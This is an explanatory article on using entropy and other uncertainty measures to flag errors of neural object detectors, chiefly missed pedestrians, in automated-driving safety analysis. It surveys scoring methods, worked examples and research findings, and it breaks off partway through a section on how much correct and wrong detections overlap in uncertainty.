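# Entropy and other uncertainty signals as indicators of object detector errors in safety analysis

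## What does an object detector output, and what counts as an error?

An object detector is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry, called a detection, consists of a rectangular box, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Automated vehicles run detectors on successive frames of sensor data, and their path-planning software brakes or steers according to the list.

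An object detector's scores look like probabilities, so a score of 0.5 seems to indicate uncertainty. Entropy expresses this uncertainty as a single number by measuring how evenly probability is spread over the possible answers. Safety engineers would like entropy to rise when the detector is wrong, especially when it has missed a person. Whether it can do so depends a good deal on how the detector produces its list of detections.

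### From a street image to a list of boxes

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the detector RetinaNet, which could be given, for example, a camera frame of a street measuring 1024 by 2048 pixels. The first part of the detector, the backbone, converts the pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that describe what each patch of the image looks like. RetinaNet uses five grids. The finest has one cell for every 8 by 8 pixels and the coarsest has one for every 128 by 128, so both small and large objects have a grid of suitable scale. Each cell has nine reference boxes, called anchors, of different sizes and shapes. One small network computes a score for each class at each anchor, and another computes four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit a nearby object.

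A candidate is an anchor with its scores and its adjusted box. Lin and colleagues report that there are usually about 100,000 candidates per image, and the layout gives nearly 393,000 for a frame of this size. Only a few cover an object. The rest lie on road, sky and walls, and a well-trained network gives them scores near zero.

Two steps shrink this mass to a usable list. First RetinaNet applies a score threshold: it drops every candidate below 0.05 and keeps at most 1,000 of the best from each grid. Many of the remaining boxes still cover the same pedestrian, because neighbouring anchors all respond to her. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it too much, goes on to the highest-scoring box still left, and repeats. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share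 divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two boxes overlap, from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. Non-maximum suppression deletes a candidate box if its IoU with a higher-scoring box exceeds a limit, which is 0.5 in RetinaNet. The remaining boxes are the detections, and engineers often apply a second, higher score threshold before the list goes to the rest of the vehicle. The list does not show which candidates were deleted, so a pedestrian can be lost at several points without any sign of it in the output.

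*Faster R-CNN* (2015) arranges these steps differently, in two stages. The first stage places nine anchors at each of roughly 2,400 positions and scores each anchor only as object or not object. The second stage sorts the highest-scoring one or two thousand into classes.

The transformer detector DETR, presented in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), always produces the same number of predictions, far more than there are objects in an image. Each prediction consists of a box and a set of probabilities over the classes, including an extra class for "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each annotated object with exactly one prediction, and the training penalty pushes all unpaired predictions towards "no object". The network thus learns to suppress duplicates, which makes NMS unnecessary. *TrackFlood* (2026) describes two forms of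 this idea in current real-time detectors. RT-DETR has 300 prediction slots, while YOLOv10 and YOLO26 keep a dense grid of about 8,400 candidates for an image of 640 by 640 pixels but learn a similar one-to-one assignment.

Detectors without NMS still need a cut-off. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, found that DETR-type models give one prediction per object a trustworthy score and push the scores of the others close to zero, even where their boxes fit the object well. The output does not mark which prediction is the trustworthy one, so users still select by score, using rules of thumb. DETR's official demonstration keeps predictions scoring above 0.7, several studies of score reliability use 0.3, and the published code of one variant, Deformable-DETR, takes the top 100 of 300 predictions.

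### Matching boxes to annotated pedestrians

Judging a detection requires annotations, the boxes that people have drawn around the objects in a test image. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) uses the common rule that a detection matches an annotated pedestrian if their IoU exceeds 0.5. A detection with such a match is correct. A missed object, or false negative, is an annotated object that no detection matches. A wrong detection, or false positive, either matches no annotation or is an extra box on a pedestrian who already has a better one.

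Suppose an image contains four annotated pedestrians, A to D, and that A and B each have an annotated box 80 pixels wide and 200 high. The detector has produced five boxes:

| Box | Score | Closest pedestrian | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | A | 0.65 | correct |
| 2 | 0.55 | A | 0.60 | wrong (surplus box) |
| 3 | 0.40 | B | 0.45 | wrong, and B is missed |
| 4 | 0.30 | C | 0.70 | correct |
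| 5 | 0.20 | none (a signpost) | 0 | wrong |

Box 1 is the same size as A's annotation but is 10 pixels too far right and 20 too low. The shared area is 70 × 180 = 12,600 pixels, the combined area is 19,400, and the IoU is 0.65. Box 3 is also the right size, but it is 30 pixels to one side of B. That is well under half the pedestrian's width, and a human observer would probably say that the detector had found her. But the IoU is 10,000 / 22,000, or 0.45, so under the rule this counts as two errors, a wrong detection and a missed pedestrian. Any evaluation includes some errors of this kind. They matter less for braking than the word "missed" suggests, so it is not very serious if an indicator fails to flag them.

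The score threshold determines which of the five boxes the detector reports. At 0.5, it reports only the first two, which gives one correct detection, one wrong detection and three missed pedestrians. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 recovers pedestrian C but also adds box 3, so there are now two wrong detections and two missed pedestrians. At 0.1, the detector also reports the signpost box but finds no more pedestrians. No threshold can recover pedestrian D, because she has no box at any score.

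### Errors that matter for braking

Standard benchmarks count every pedestrian above a certain size and visibility equally. The usual metric for pedestrian detectors is the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over nine threshold settings. Equal weighting is poorly suited to vehicle safety, because a missed person on the road directly ahead can be killed within two seconds, while one in a distant crowd on the pavement may never come near the car.

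Feifel and colleagues tried to separate safety-critical pedestrians from the rest when counting errors. They sorted the annotated pedestrians in the validation images of CityPersons, a dataset of German and other European street scenes, into five categories. Three categories cover people partly hidden behind things such as cars or signs (364 pedestrians), behind other people (438), or behind both (130). The clearly visible pedestrians are split by their height in the image into foreground (348) and background (1,269). The height threshold comes from a braking calculation. A car at 30 km/h, with a processing time of 0.4 seconds, a low friction coefficient of 0.3 and some added margin, needs about 22 metres to stop, and at that distance a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels tall in the image. Clearly visible pedestrians at least that tall count as foreground, and Feifel and colleagues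 treat these as the safety-critical ones.

They classified wrong detections by how much each would disturb the vehicle. A scale error is a box centred on a pedestrian but of the wrong size. A localisation error, such as box 2 or 3 in the example, overlaps a pedestrian with an IoU of at least 0.25 but does not match. The remaining wrong detections, such as the signpost, are ghost detections, which are unrelated to any pedestrian. These are the most disruptive because the car may brake unnecessarily.

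The categories are rough. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives a stopping distance of about 45 metres, so the foreground grows with speed. A person's height in the image also doesn't indicate whether they are in the vehicle's path. The foreground contains only clearly visible people, so a child half hidden by a parked car ten metres ahead is placed in an occlusion category, even though that child is among the most urgent pedestrians to detect.

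Even so, sorting the errors changes how detectors compare. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 pedestrian detectors, 11 runs for each of four network designs. On the standard benchmark, the best design missed 9.1% on average and the worst 11.6%. When the count covered only foreground pedestrians, with thresholds set by ghost detections alone, these two designs missed 1.6% and 1.9%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The design that had ranked second on the benchmark now ranked last. The benchmark figure mostly reflects small, distant pedestrians.

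For each of the 44 detectors, Feifel and colleagues also looked for the highest score threshold that minimized the number of missed foreground pedestrians. Seven detectors still missed at least one at 0.01, the lowest threshold tested. The worst foreground miss rate at that threshold was 0.29%, or one person in 348. Lowering the threshold to reduce misses also led to ghost detections. Even the detector with the fewest produced 0.48 per image, or about one in every two images, and its design had the worst benchmark average. The best threshold varied so much between training runs of the same design that each trained network needed its own.

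These results are encouraging for large, visible pedestrians, but they establish little about safety. The threshold was fitted to the same images used to test it. If the 348 people are treated as independent cases, zero misses is still compatible with a true miss rate of almost 0.9%.

### Judging a detection without annotations

All these counts depend on annotations, which aren't available to a car on the road. Engineers who search weeks of recorded driving for dangerous failures have a similar problem, because nobody can label every frame. They need an indicator, a number computed only from the detector and its input that tends to be high where an annotator would have found an error. In the vehicle, a runtime monitor could use this number to raise an alarm when an error seems likely. In development, engineers could use it to select images for a person to check.

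Uncertainty signals are usually computed from the class scores, which detectors produce with either a softmax or a sigmoid function. Softmax converts a network's raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so raising the probability of "cyclist" lowers that of at least one other class. RetinaNet uses a sigmoid function, which maps each raw score to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The scores for one candidate can therefore all be near zero, or several can be high at once. Predictive entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. It can be computed directly from softmax probabilities, but computing it from sigmoid scores requires a further convention.

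Researchers also distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) gives a camera image taken at night as an example of aleatoric uncertainty and an object absent from the training data as an example of epistemic uncertainty. More training images would help with the unfamiliar object but would do little to reduce the uncertainty caused by darkness.

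A score or other indicator can be judged on calibration and on ranking, which are separate properties. Calibration is the agreement between confidence scores and the observed share of correct detections. For example, about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Ranking is measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that an indicator gives a higher value to a randomly chosen error than to a randomly chosen correct case. An AUROC of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. A detector that gave every detection a score of 0.8 and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its score would have an AUROC of 0.5 and would be useless for finding errors.

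Both measures also depend on which cases are included. Park and colleagues point out that the usual calibration error ignores missed objects, so a detector can lower this error by discarding nearly all its predictions. An AUROC over reported detections can show that an indicator separates correct boxes from wrong ones, but it also ignores missed objects, such as an undetected pedestrian, because they have no box to rank.

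In the car industry, this work belongs under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is covered by ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise because a function is insufficiently specified or does not perform well enough. Faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug fall under a different standard, ISO 26262. If every part of a camera system works as designed but the system overlooks a pedestrian in heavy rain, the miss is a SOTIF problem. The rain is the triggering condition, which is the specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they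 are known, and try to reduce the risk from the hazardous ones, known and unknown. An indicator that works without annotations is attractive mainly for the unknown hazardous scenarios.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI components, with clauses on safety analysis and on measures during operation. ISO lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on machine learning, but ISO says it does not detail specific methods such as deep neural networks. A manufacturer who wants to rely on entropy therefore has to show that it works for the detector they use.

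## How is the uncertainty of a detection calculated?

The simplest uncertainty measures use only the class scores the detector already computes. Others need several predictions for the same image, extra outputs from the network, or a second model that learns from the detector's past errors.

### Entropy of the class scores

Suppose a detector with a softmax output assigns a detection the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for $K$ classes. The predictive entropy is

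$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

where a class with probability zero contributes nothing. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits. Many programs use natural logarithms instead, which make every value smaller by a factor of 0.69, so an entropy threshold means little unless its author also states the base.

A detection with probabilities of 0.7 for "pedestrian", 0.2 for "cyclist" and 0.1 for "car" has an entropy of 1.16 bits, the sum of the terms 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) gives the maximum entropy as $\log K$, reached when all $K$ classes are equally probable. For three classes the maximum is 1.58 bits, so this detection is at 73% of the maximum. For 80 classes the maximum is 6.32 bits. Dividing the entropy by $\log K$ puts detectors with different numbers of classes on the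 same scale from 0 to 1.

Softmax entropy contains information that the confidence score lacks. If the probabilities were 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the score would still be 0.7 but the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, because only two classes would remain possible.

The entropy also depends on which classes are included in the sum. DETR's softmax includes a "no object" class. A prediction with 0.9 for "no object", 0.05 for "pedestrian" and 0.05 for "cyclist" has an entropy of 0.57 bits, which mainly reflects doubt about whether there is an object. If an engineer drops "no object" and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1, the entropy rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two classes, and reflects only doubt about the object's class.

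A sigmoid score $s$ for one class has a binary entropy, which treats the score as the probability of "yes" and $1-s$ as the probability of "no":

$$h(s)=-s\log s-(1-s)\log(1-s)$$

Binary entropy peaks at 1 bit for a score of 0.5 and falls equally on both sides. The five boxes in the earlier example had scores of 0.92, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, so their entropies are 0.40, 0.99, 0.97, 0.88 and 0.72 bits. The wrong box on the signpost (score 0.20) therefore has lower entropy than the correct box on pedestrian C (score 0.30).

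For a detector with a single class, such as pedestrians, this entropy gives no information beyond the score. Among detections with scores above 0.5, entropy rises as the score falls, so both indicators have the same AUROC. Below 0.5, entropy falls with the score, so a very low score counts as certainty that there is no object.

When a detector gives each class its own sigmoid score, engineers need a rule for combining the scores into one uncertainty value. They can add up the binary entropies of all classes, use only the highest-scoring class, or rescale the scores to sum to 1 and apply the entropy formula used for softmax scores. The choice can greatly change the result. For example, a candidate on empty road might have scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Its binary entropies add up to 0.30 bits out of a possible 3, which makes it almost certain background. After rescaling, the scores become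 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy is 1.5 bits out of a possible 1.58, which makes the same candidate almost maximally uncertain.

### Generalised entropy in runtime monitoring

Shannon entropy, the formula above, reacts weakly to small doubts. For probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005 it is 0.09 bits, or 6% of the maximum. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe a more sensitive alternative for runtime monitors, the generalised entropy:

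$$G_\gamma(p)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k^{\gamma}(1-p_k)^{\gamma},\qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

It reaches its minimum and maximum in the same cases as Shannon entropy, but a smaller $\gamma$ makes it rise more steeply near certainty. For the same three probabilities, it is at 17% of its maximum with $\gamma=0.5$ and 70% with $\gamma=0.1$.

In *GEN*, Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) proposed this score for image classifiers and found that its sensitivity to small probabilities causes a problem when there are many classes. With $\gamma=0.1$, a class with a probability of one in a million still contributes 0.25, while no class can contribute more than 0.87. Random variation among hundreds of negligible classes can then outweigh real uncertainty between two likely ones. Liu and colleagues therefore sum only over the $M$ most probable classes. This step is less necessary for a driving detector with seven or ten classes.

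Collision entropy, $-\log\sum_k p_k^2$, instead gives more weight to large probabilities because it squares each one. For the example with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.89 bits. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes it among its scores.

Liu and colleagues designed their score to find out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data), in particular objects of classes that the network never learned. This differs from finding wrong detections in general, because a detector can misplace a box on an ordinary pedestrian or give a sensible result for an unusual one.

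Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, applied generalised entropy to object detectors, which requires two thresholds. The monitor computes an uncertainty score for each box that passes the detector's own score threshold. It then compares that uncertainty score with an alarm threshold, which they set so that 95% of detected objects from known classes pass. The monitor computes no uncertainty score if the detector reports no box.

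### Several predictions for one image

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles produce several predictions for one image to estimate whether a slightly different network would have given the same answer, which a single set of probabilities cannot show.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training and runs the network repeatedly on the same image, so each run uses a slightly different set of units. Feng and colleagues report that 10 to 50 runs are usual. In their comparison, they used 10 runs of RetinaNet with a dropout rate of 0.1 and found that higher rates reduced the detector's accuracy by up to 10%. They applied dropout only in the final layers that compute scores and boxes, so the backbone needs to run only once per image. However, the variation between runs cannot reflect uncertainty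 about the features that the backbone extracts.

An ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, with the same design but different random starting weights and a different order of training images. The amount of training, memory and computation needed grows in proportion to the number of networks.

Both methods average the class probabilities. If member $t$ of $T$ (one dropout run or one network) gives the distribution $p^{(t)}$, the combined prediction is

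$$\bar p=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p^{(t)}$$

Averaging an ensemble's predictions is straightforward for image classifiers, because every member classifies the same image. In an ensemble of detectors, each member returns its own list of boxes, and these lists can differ in length and order. Engineers therefore have to decide which boxes belong to the same object before averaging them.

One approach groups the detections that remain after each member has carried out non-maximum suppression. Feng and colleagues use the Basic Sequential Algorithmic Scheme, which goes through the detections one at a time, adds a box to an existing group if they overlap enough, and otherwise starts a new group. Their review reports that this scheme gave better uncertainty values than the Hungarian algorithm, a more elaborate matching method. Their comparison required a strict IoU of 0.9. Two boxes 80 pixels wide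 and of equal height fall into separate groups if one is 5 pixels to the side of the other, because their IoU is 0.88.

The calculated uncertainty also depends on how absent boxes are counted. Suppose three of five members report a pedestrian with a score of 0.9 and the other two report nothing there. Averaging only the three reported scores gives 0.9 and a binary entropy of 0.47 bits. Counting the two absent boxes as zeros gives an average of 0.54 and an entropy of 0.995 bits, almost the maximum. Averaging only the reported boxes hides the strongest sign of disagreement, unless the engineer also records how many members contributed.

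A second approach combines candidates before non-maximum suppression. RetinaNet's anchors have the same positions in every member, so the scores can be averaged at each anchor without grouping boxes by overlap. The average includes members that gave the location a very low score. Non-maximum suppression then runs once, on the averages. Scores cannot be averaged by prediction slot in the same way for an ensemble of DETR networks, because separately trained networks can use the same slot for different objects, so their boxes still need to be matched by position.

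The output redundancy method also gets a set of samples from a single run, with little extra computation and no change to the network. It collects the duplicate boxes that non-maximum suppression would delete and calculates the average and spread of their class probabilities. Because the duplicates all come from the same weights, their spread does not measure how a differently trained network would respond.

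### Splitting the entropy into two parts

The entropy of the averaged prediction mixes two things, doubt within each member and disagreement between members. The following identity separates them:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H\!\left(p^{(t)}\right)}_{\text{mean member entropy}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The mutual information $I$ is the entropy of the members' average distribution minus the average of the members' entropies. It is zero if all members give the same distribution and grows as they diverge.

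Two cases with two classes and two members show the difference:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared doubt | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Disagreement | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

With shared doubt, both networks split their probability between classes, as they might for a blurred figure that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist. With disagreement, each network confidently predicts a different class, which suggests that the training data did not determine which class is right. The averaged probabilities are identical in both cases, so total entropy cannot distinguish them.

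Researchers commonly interpret the mean member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, but the correspondence is approximate. Feng and colleagues caution that the two kinds are not mutually exclusive, and that a model of one may capture some of the other. Mutual information also measures only the variation among the trained or sampled members, so it will be close to zero if all five networks learned the same mistake from the same images.

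Mutual information cannot exceed $\log K$ for $K$ classes or $\log T$ for $T$ members. Feng and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, which is right for two classes when measured in bits. Because the limit depends on the number of members, a threshold chosen for two members has no obvious meaning for ten.

### Uncertainty about the box

Class entropy does not directly measure how accurately the box is placed. A detector can assign the pedestrian class a probability close to 1 and still put the box 30 pixels to one side, as with pedestrian B in the earlier example.

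A detector can learn to estimate its own box error if its designers add an output for the variance of each box coordinate. For a true coordinate $y$, a predicted coordinate $\hat\mu$ and a predicted variance $\hat\sigma^2$, training minimises

$$L=\frac{(y-\hat\mu)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}+\frac{\log\hat\sigma^2}{2}$$

This method is called loss attenuation, because a large predicted variance weakens the penalty for a large error. The second term prevents the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. Suppose the left edge of a box is off by 10 pixels. The loss is 13.2 if the predicted standard deviation is 2 pixels, 2.8 if it is 10 pixels, and 3.9 if it is 50 pixels. The loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation equals the actual error. The actual error is unavailable when the network makes a prediction, so the network learns to predict the typical error for objects that look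 similar, such as distant or half-hidden ones. The method needs only the usual box annotations.

For classification, the network likewise predicts a mean and a variance for each raw class score. It then draws random samples from these distributions and converts each sample into probabilities with softmax.

A variance in pixels needs to be set against the size of the object. A standard deviation of 8 pixels is 10% of the width of a nearby pedestrian who is 80 pixels wide, but 50% of the width of a distant one who is 16 pixels wide. Shifting both boxes sideways by 8 pixels reduces the IoU to 0.82 for the near pedestrian, which is still a match, and to 0.33 for the distant one, which is not. Dividing horizontal deviations by box width and vertical ones by box height corrects for this:

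$$u_x=\frac{\hat\sigma_x}{w},\qquad u_y=\frac{\hat\sigma_y}{h}$$

Without this correction, an alarm threshold in pixels would mainly flag large, close objects. RetinaNet predicts shifts as fractions of the anchor's size, so its raw variances are already relative to that size. The problem appears only after conversion to pixels.

If several members each predict a box, their disagreement provides a second estimate. The total variance of a coordinate splits in much the same way as entropy:

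$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat\mu_t^2-\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat\mu_t\Big)^2}_{\text{disagreement between members}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat\sigma_t^2}_{\text{mean predicted variance}}$$

Suppose three ensemble members place the left edge of a box at 100, 104 and 108 pixels, and each predicts a variance of 9. Their disagreement, which is the variance of the three positions, is 10.7. Adding the mean predicted variance of 9 gives a total variance of 19.7, or a standard deviation of 4.4 pixels. The disagreement can still be calculated for an ordinary detector that doesn't predict variance.

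The grouping rule limits how much the boxes in a group can differ. If a group accepts only boxes with an IoU of at least 0.9, boxes that differ more end up in other groups. A low box variance can then mean either that the members agreed or that the rule put their differing boxes in separate groups.

### Gradient-based scores

During training, a network compares its prediction with the annotation and computes a gradient, which specifies how much and in which direction to change each weight. A good prediction usually requires little change. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues, 2021) uses the size of this change as an uncertainty measure for a detector in operation.

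No annotation is available at that point, so the method treats the detector's own output as if it were the annotation. For a classifier, it converts the predicted probabilities into a definite label and computes the gradient that training on this label would produce:

$$g=\nabla_w L\big(\hat y(x,w),\,\hat y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $w$ the weights, $L$ the training loss and $\hat y$ the prediction, with the second $\hat y$ held fixed as the label. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the raw class scores is $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, with length 0.37. For 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the length is 0.02. This part of the gradient depends only on the class probabilities, so it must overlap somewhat with entropy. Riedlinger and colleagues cite a survey that found a strong correlation between the two in image classifiers. Any additional information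 must come from the network's internal activations and the loss terms for the box.

This is harder for a detector because an image usually contains several objects. If the method took one detection as the complete annotation, the loss would penalise every other detection in the image, including the correct ones. Riedlinger and colleagues therefore compare the chosen detection only with nearby boxes of the same class, which are treated as candidates for the same object. They summarise the gradient by its length, minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, separately for different parts of the loss and different layers.

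The method rests on a heuristic argument. Riedlinger and colleagues acknowledge that a large error need not produce a large gradient in a network of this kind. A confidently wrong prediction may also closely match its self-generated label, in which case the gradient is small.

### Evidential scores

An evidential network tries to separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge in a single run. It replaces the softmax output with a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class. Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, a study of detecting drones, use the standard formulas:

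$$\alpha_k=e_k+1,\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k,\qquad \hat p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

The values $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The vacuity $u$ is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. With two classes and no evidence for either, the predicted probabilities are both 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, and the vacuity is 1. With 49 units of evidence for each class, the probabilities and entropy are the same, but the vacuity is 0.02.

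How meaningful the evidence is depends on the training. The training loss rewards evidence for the correct class, and a second term in the loss, introduced gradually, penalises evidence for the wrong classes. The annotations do not specify how much evidence an image should provide.

Durasov and colleagues, cited by Golovchits and colleagues, found that the usual evidential loss does not transfer directly to detection, because the very large number of background candidates makes the network underconfident about real objects. The loss is also always zero when there is only one class, so the network learns nothing from it. A detector trained only on pedestrians or only on drones therefore needs "background" as a second class.

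How designers add the background class determines whether vacuity can be useful. In one experiment, Golovchits and colleagues trained a detector to produce evidence for both "drone" and "background", so vacuity could vary separately from the class probability. In another, they fixed the background value at $\alpha=1$. The drone probability is then $\hat p=\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ and the vacuity is $2/(\alpha+1)$, which equals $2(1-\hat p)$. Vacuity is therefore the score on a different scale and cannot rank detections differently. Overall, they found no usable signal in vacuity beyond entropy or the detection score.

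### Learning which detections are correct

The measures so far all use fixed formulas. By contrast, a meta-classifier is a small second model that learns from examples how measurements of a detection relate to errors. It uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the detection is correct.

MetaDetect, an earlier method that Riedlinger and colleagues build on, computes many of these numbers from the boxes that non-maximum suppression deletes. For each reported detection, it collects the overlapping candidate boxes and measures features such as their number and the spread of their scores, positions and sizes. These features can distinguish a pedestrian detection with thirty similar candidate boxes from one with a single isolated box, even if both have the same reported score.

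To train the meta-classifier, engineers run the finished detector on annotated images and label each detection as correct or wrong by the IoU rule. Riedlinger and colleagues use gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. They chose it because earlier experiments showed a highly non-linear relation between uncertainty measures and errors. For example, a tree can learn that a wide spread of candidate boxes is normal for large objects but suggests an error for small ones. A related model, meta-regression, predicts the IoU of a detection with the true object, which helps distinguish a slightly misplaced box from a false detection, such as a box on a signpost.

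A meta-classifier's inputs can include entropy, dropout variation, gradient scores or any combination of these, so it can be used to test whether one measure adds information to the others. Comparing a meta-classifier with raw entropy is complicated by the fact that only the meta-classifier is trained on labelled errors. A fairer test compares a meta-classifier trained on the detector's score alone with one trained on that score plus the new measure.

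Riedlinger and colleagues also use the meta-classifier's estimated probability in place of the detector's score threshold. The detector outputs more low-scoring boxes than usual, and the meta-classifier selects which boxes to keep. This can recover a pedestrian detection that the score threshold would have removed, but only if the detector produced a box for the pedestrian and non-maximum suppression did not remove it.

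### What each measure requires

| Measure | Access to the detector | Training | Extra computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon or generalised entropy | all class scores of each detection | none | negligible |
| Output redundancy | candidates before non-maximum suppression | none | grouping of boxes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | internal layers | retraining, unless the network already has dropout | often 10 to 50 runs of all or part of the network |
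| Ensemble | outputs of every network | several complete networks | one run per network |
| Predicted box variance | output layers and training loss | retraining | negligible; one run |
| Gradient-based score | weights, training loss and candidates | none | a gradient calculation for each detection |
| Evidential score | output layers and training loss | retraining | negligible; one run |
| Meta-classifier | whatever its input features need | a small model trained on annotated detections | small, plus the cost of its inputs |

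Mutual information and disagreement between boxes are calculated from dropout or ensemble samples, so they need the same runs as those methods. Riedlinger and colleagues estimate that gradient-based scores take about as many arithmetic operations as Monte Carlo dropout, but the gradients have to be computed one after another, while dropout passes can run in parallel.

The choice of uncertainty measure may depend on which detector outputs are available. Liu and colleagues designed their score to use only softmax outputs because commercial networks are often black boxes with confidential training data. Some suppliers may not provide even these outputs. A camera with a built-in detector may provide only a box, a class name and one score for each object. A vehicle manufacturer can then calculate the binary entropy of the score, or train a meta-classifier on the score and the position and size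 of the box. It cannot calculate softmax entropy, because the camera does not output the probabilities of the other classes.

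## Does high entropy mark wrong detections?

Researchers have found with several detectors and datasets that wrong detections tend to have higher entropy than correct ones. But their entropy ranges overlap a good deal, so a threshold that removes wrong detections also removes correct ones. The detector's confidence score often separates the two groups at least as well as entropy does.

### Early results with unfamiliar objects

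Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) were the first to apply Monte Carlo dropout to object detection, in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*. They were interested in robots, which often encounter objects from classes their detector never learned. The detector may then label such an object as a known class. Miller and colleagues call this an open-set error, and they expected such detections to have high entropy.

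Their detector, SSD, was trained on the everyday classes of COCO, a standard dataset of photographs. They tested it on 30,000 rendered images of indoor rooms, in which 100 of the 182 kinds of object were outside its training classes. They rejected every detection whose entropy exceeded a threshold, then measured precision (the share of reported detections that are correct) and recall (the share of objects from its training classes that the detector finds). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

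Entropy helped even without dropout. At its best F1 score, plain SSD made 18,331 open-set errors, with 32.8% precision and 16.5% recall. Adding a threshold on the entropy of its softmax scores cut open-set errors by 31%, to 12,638, at the best setting. Precision rose to 39.2%, and recall fell slightly, to 16.0%.

The effect on a single image could be very different. In one photograph from a robot, SSD drew two boxes on a person and four on a drinks shelf, which it labelled "refrigerator". An entropy threshold of 0.64 removed both boxes on the person but only two of the refrigerator boxes. When Miller and colleagues averaged the scores over many dropout runs and applied the same threshold, it kept one box on the person and removed all the refrigerator boxes.

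With ten dropout runs, the detector could also match the F1 score of plain SSD with only 8,225 open-set errors. At the same precision as plain SSD, dropout raised recall by 12.3 percentage points. Some of this gain has little to do with entropy, because repeated runs also find objects that a single run misses. They also produce more false detections. At its best F1 score, the version with 42 runs made 32,034 open-set errors, 75% more than plain SSD. One run took 0.05 seconds, so 42 runs of the whole network took about two seconds.

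In *Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Object Detectors in Safety-Critical Applications*, Le, Diehl and colleagues (2018) studied aleatoric uncertainty in automated driving. They adapted an existing method and proposed another that needs less computation and works from the multiple boxes a detector produces. Both methods could assign high uncertainty to wrong detections. A filter also needs correct detections to have low uncertainty, and it becomes less useful the more the two groups overlap.

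### How much do correct and wrong detections overlap?

Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, measured how much correct and wrong detections overlap in uncertainty. They set the uncertainty threshold to keep 95% of correct detections and counted how many wrong ones it removed. An uninformative indicator would remove about 5% of the wrong detections, the same share as of the correct ones.

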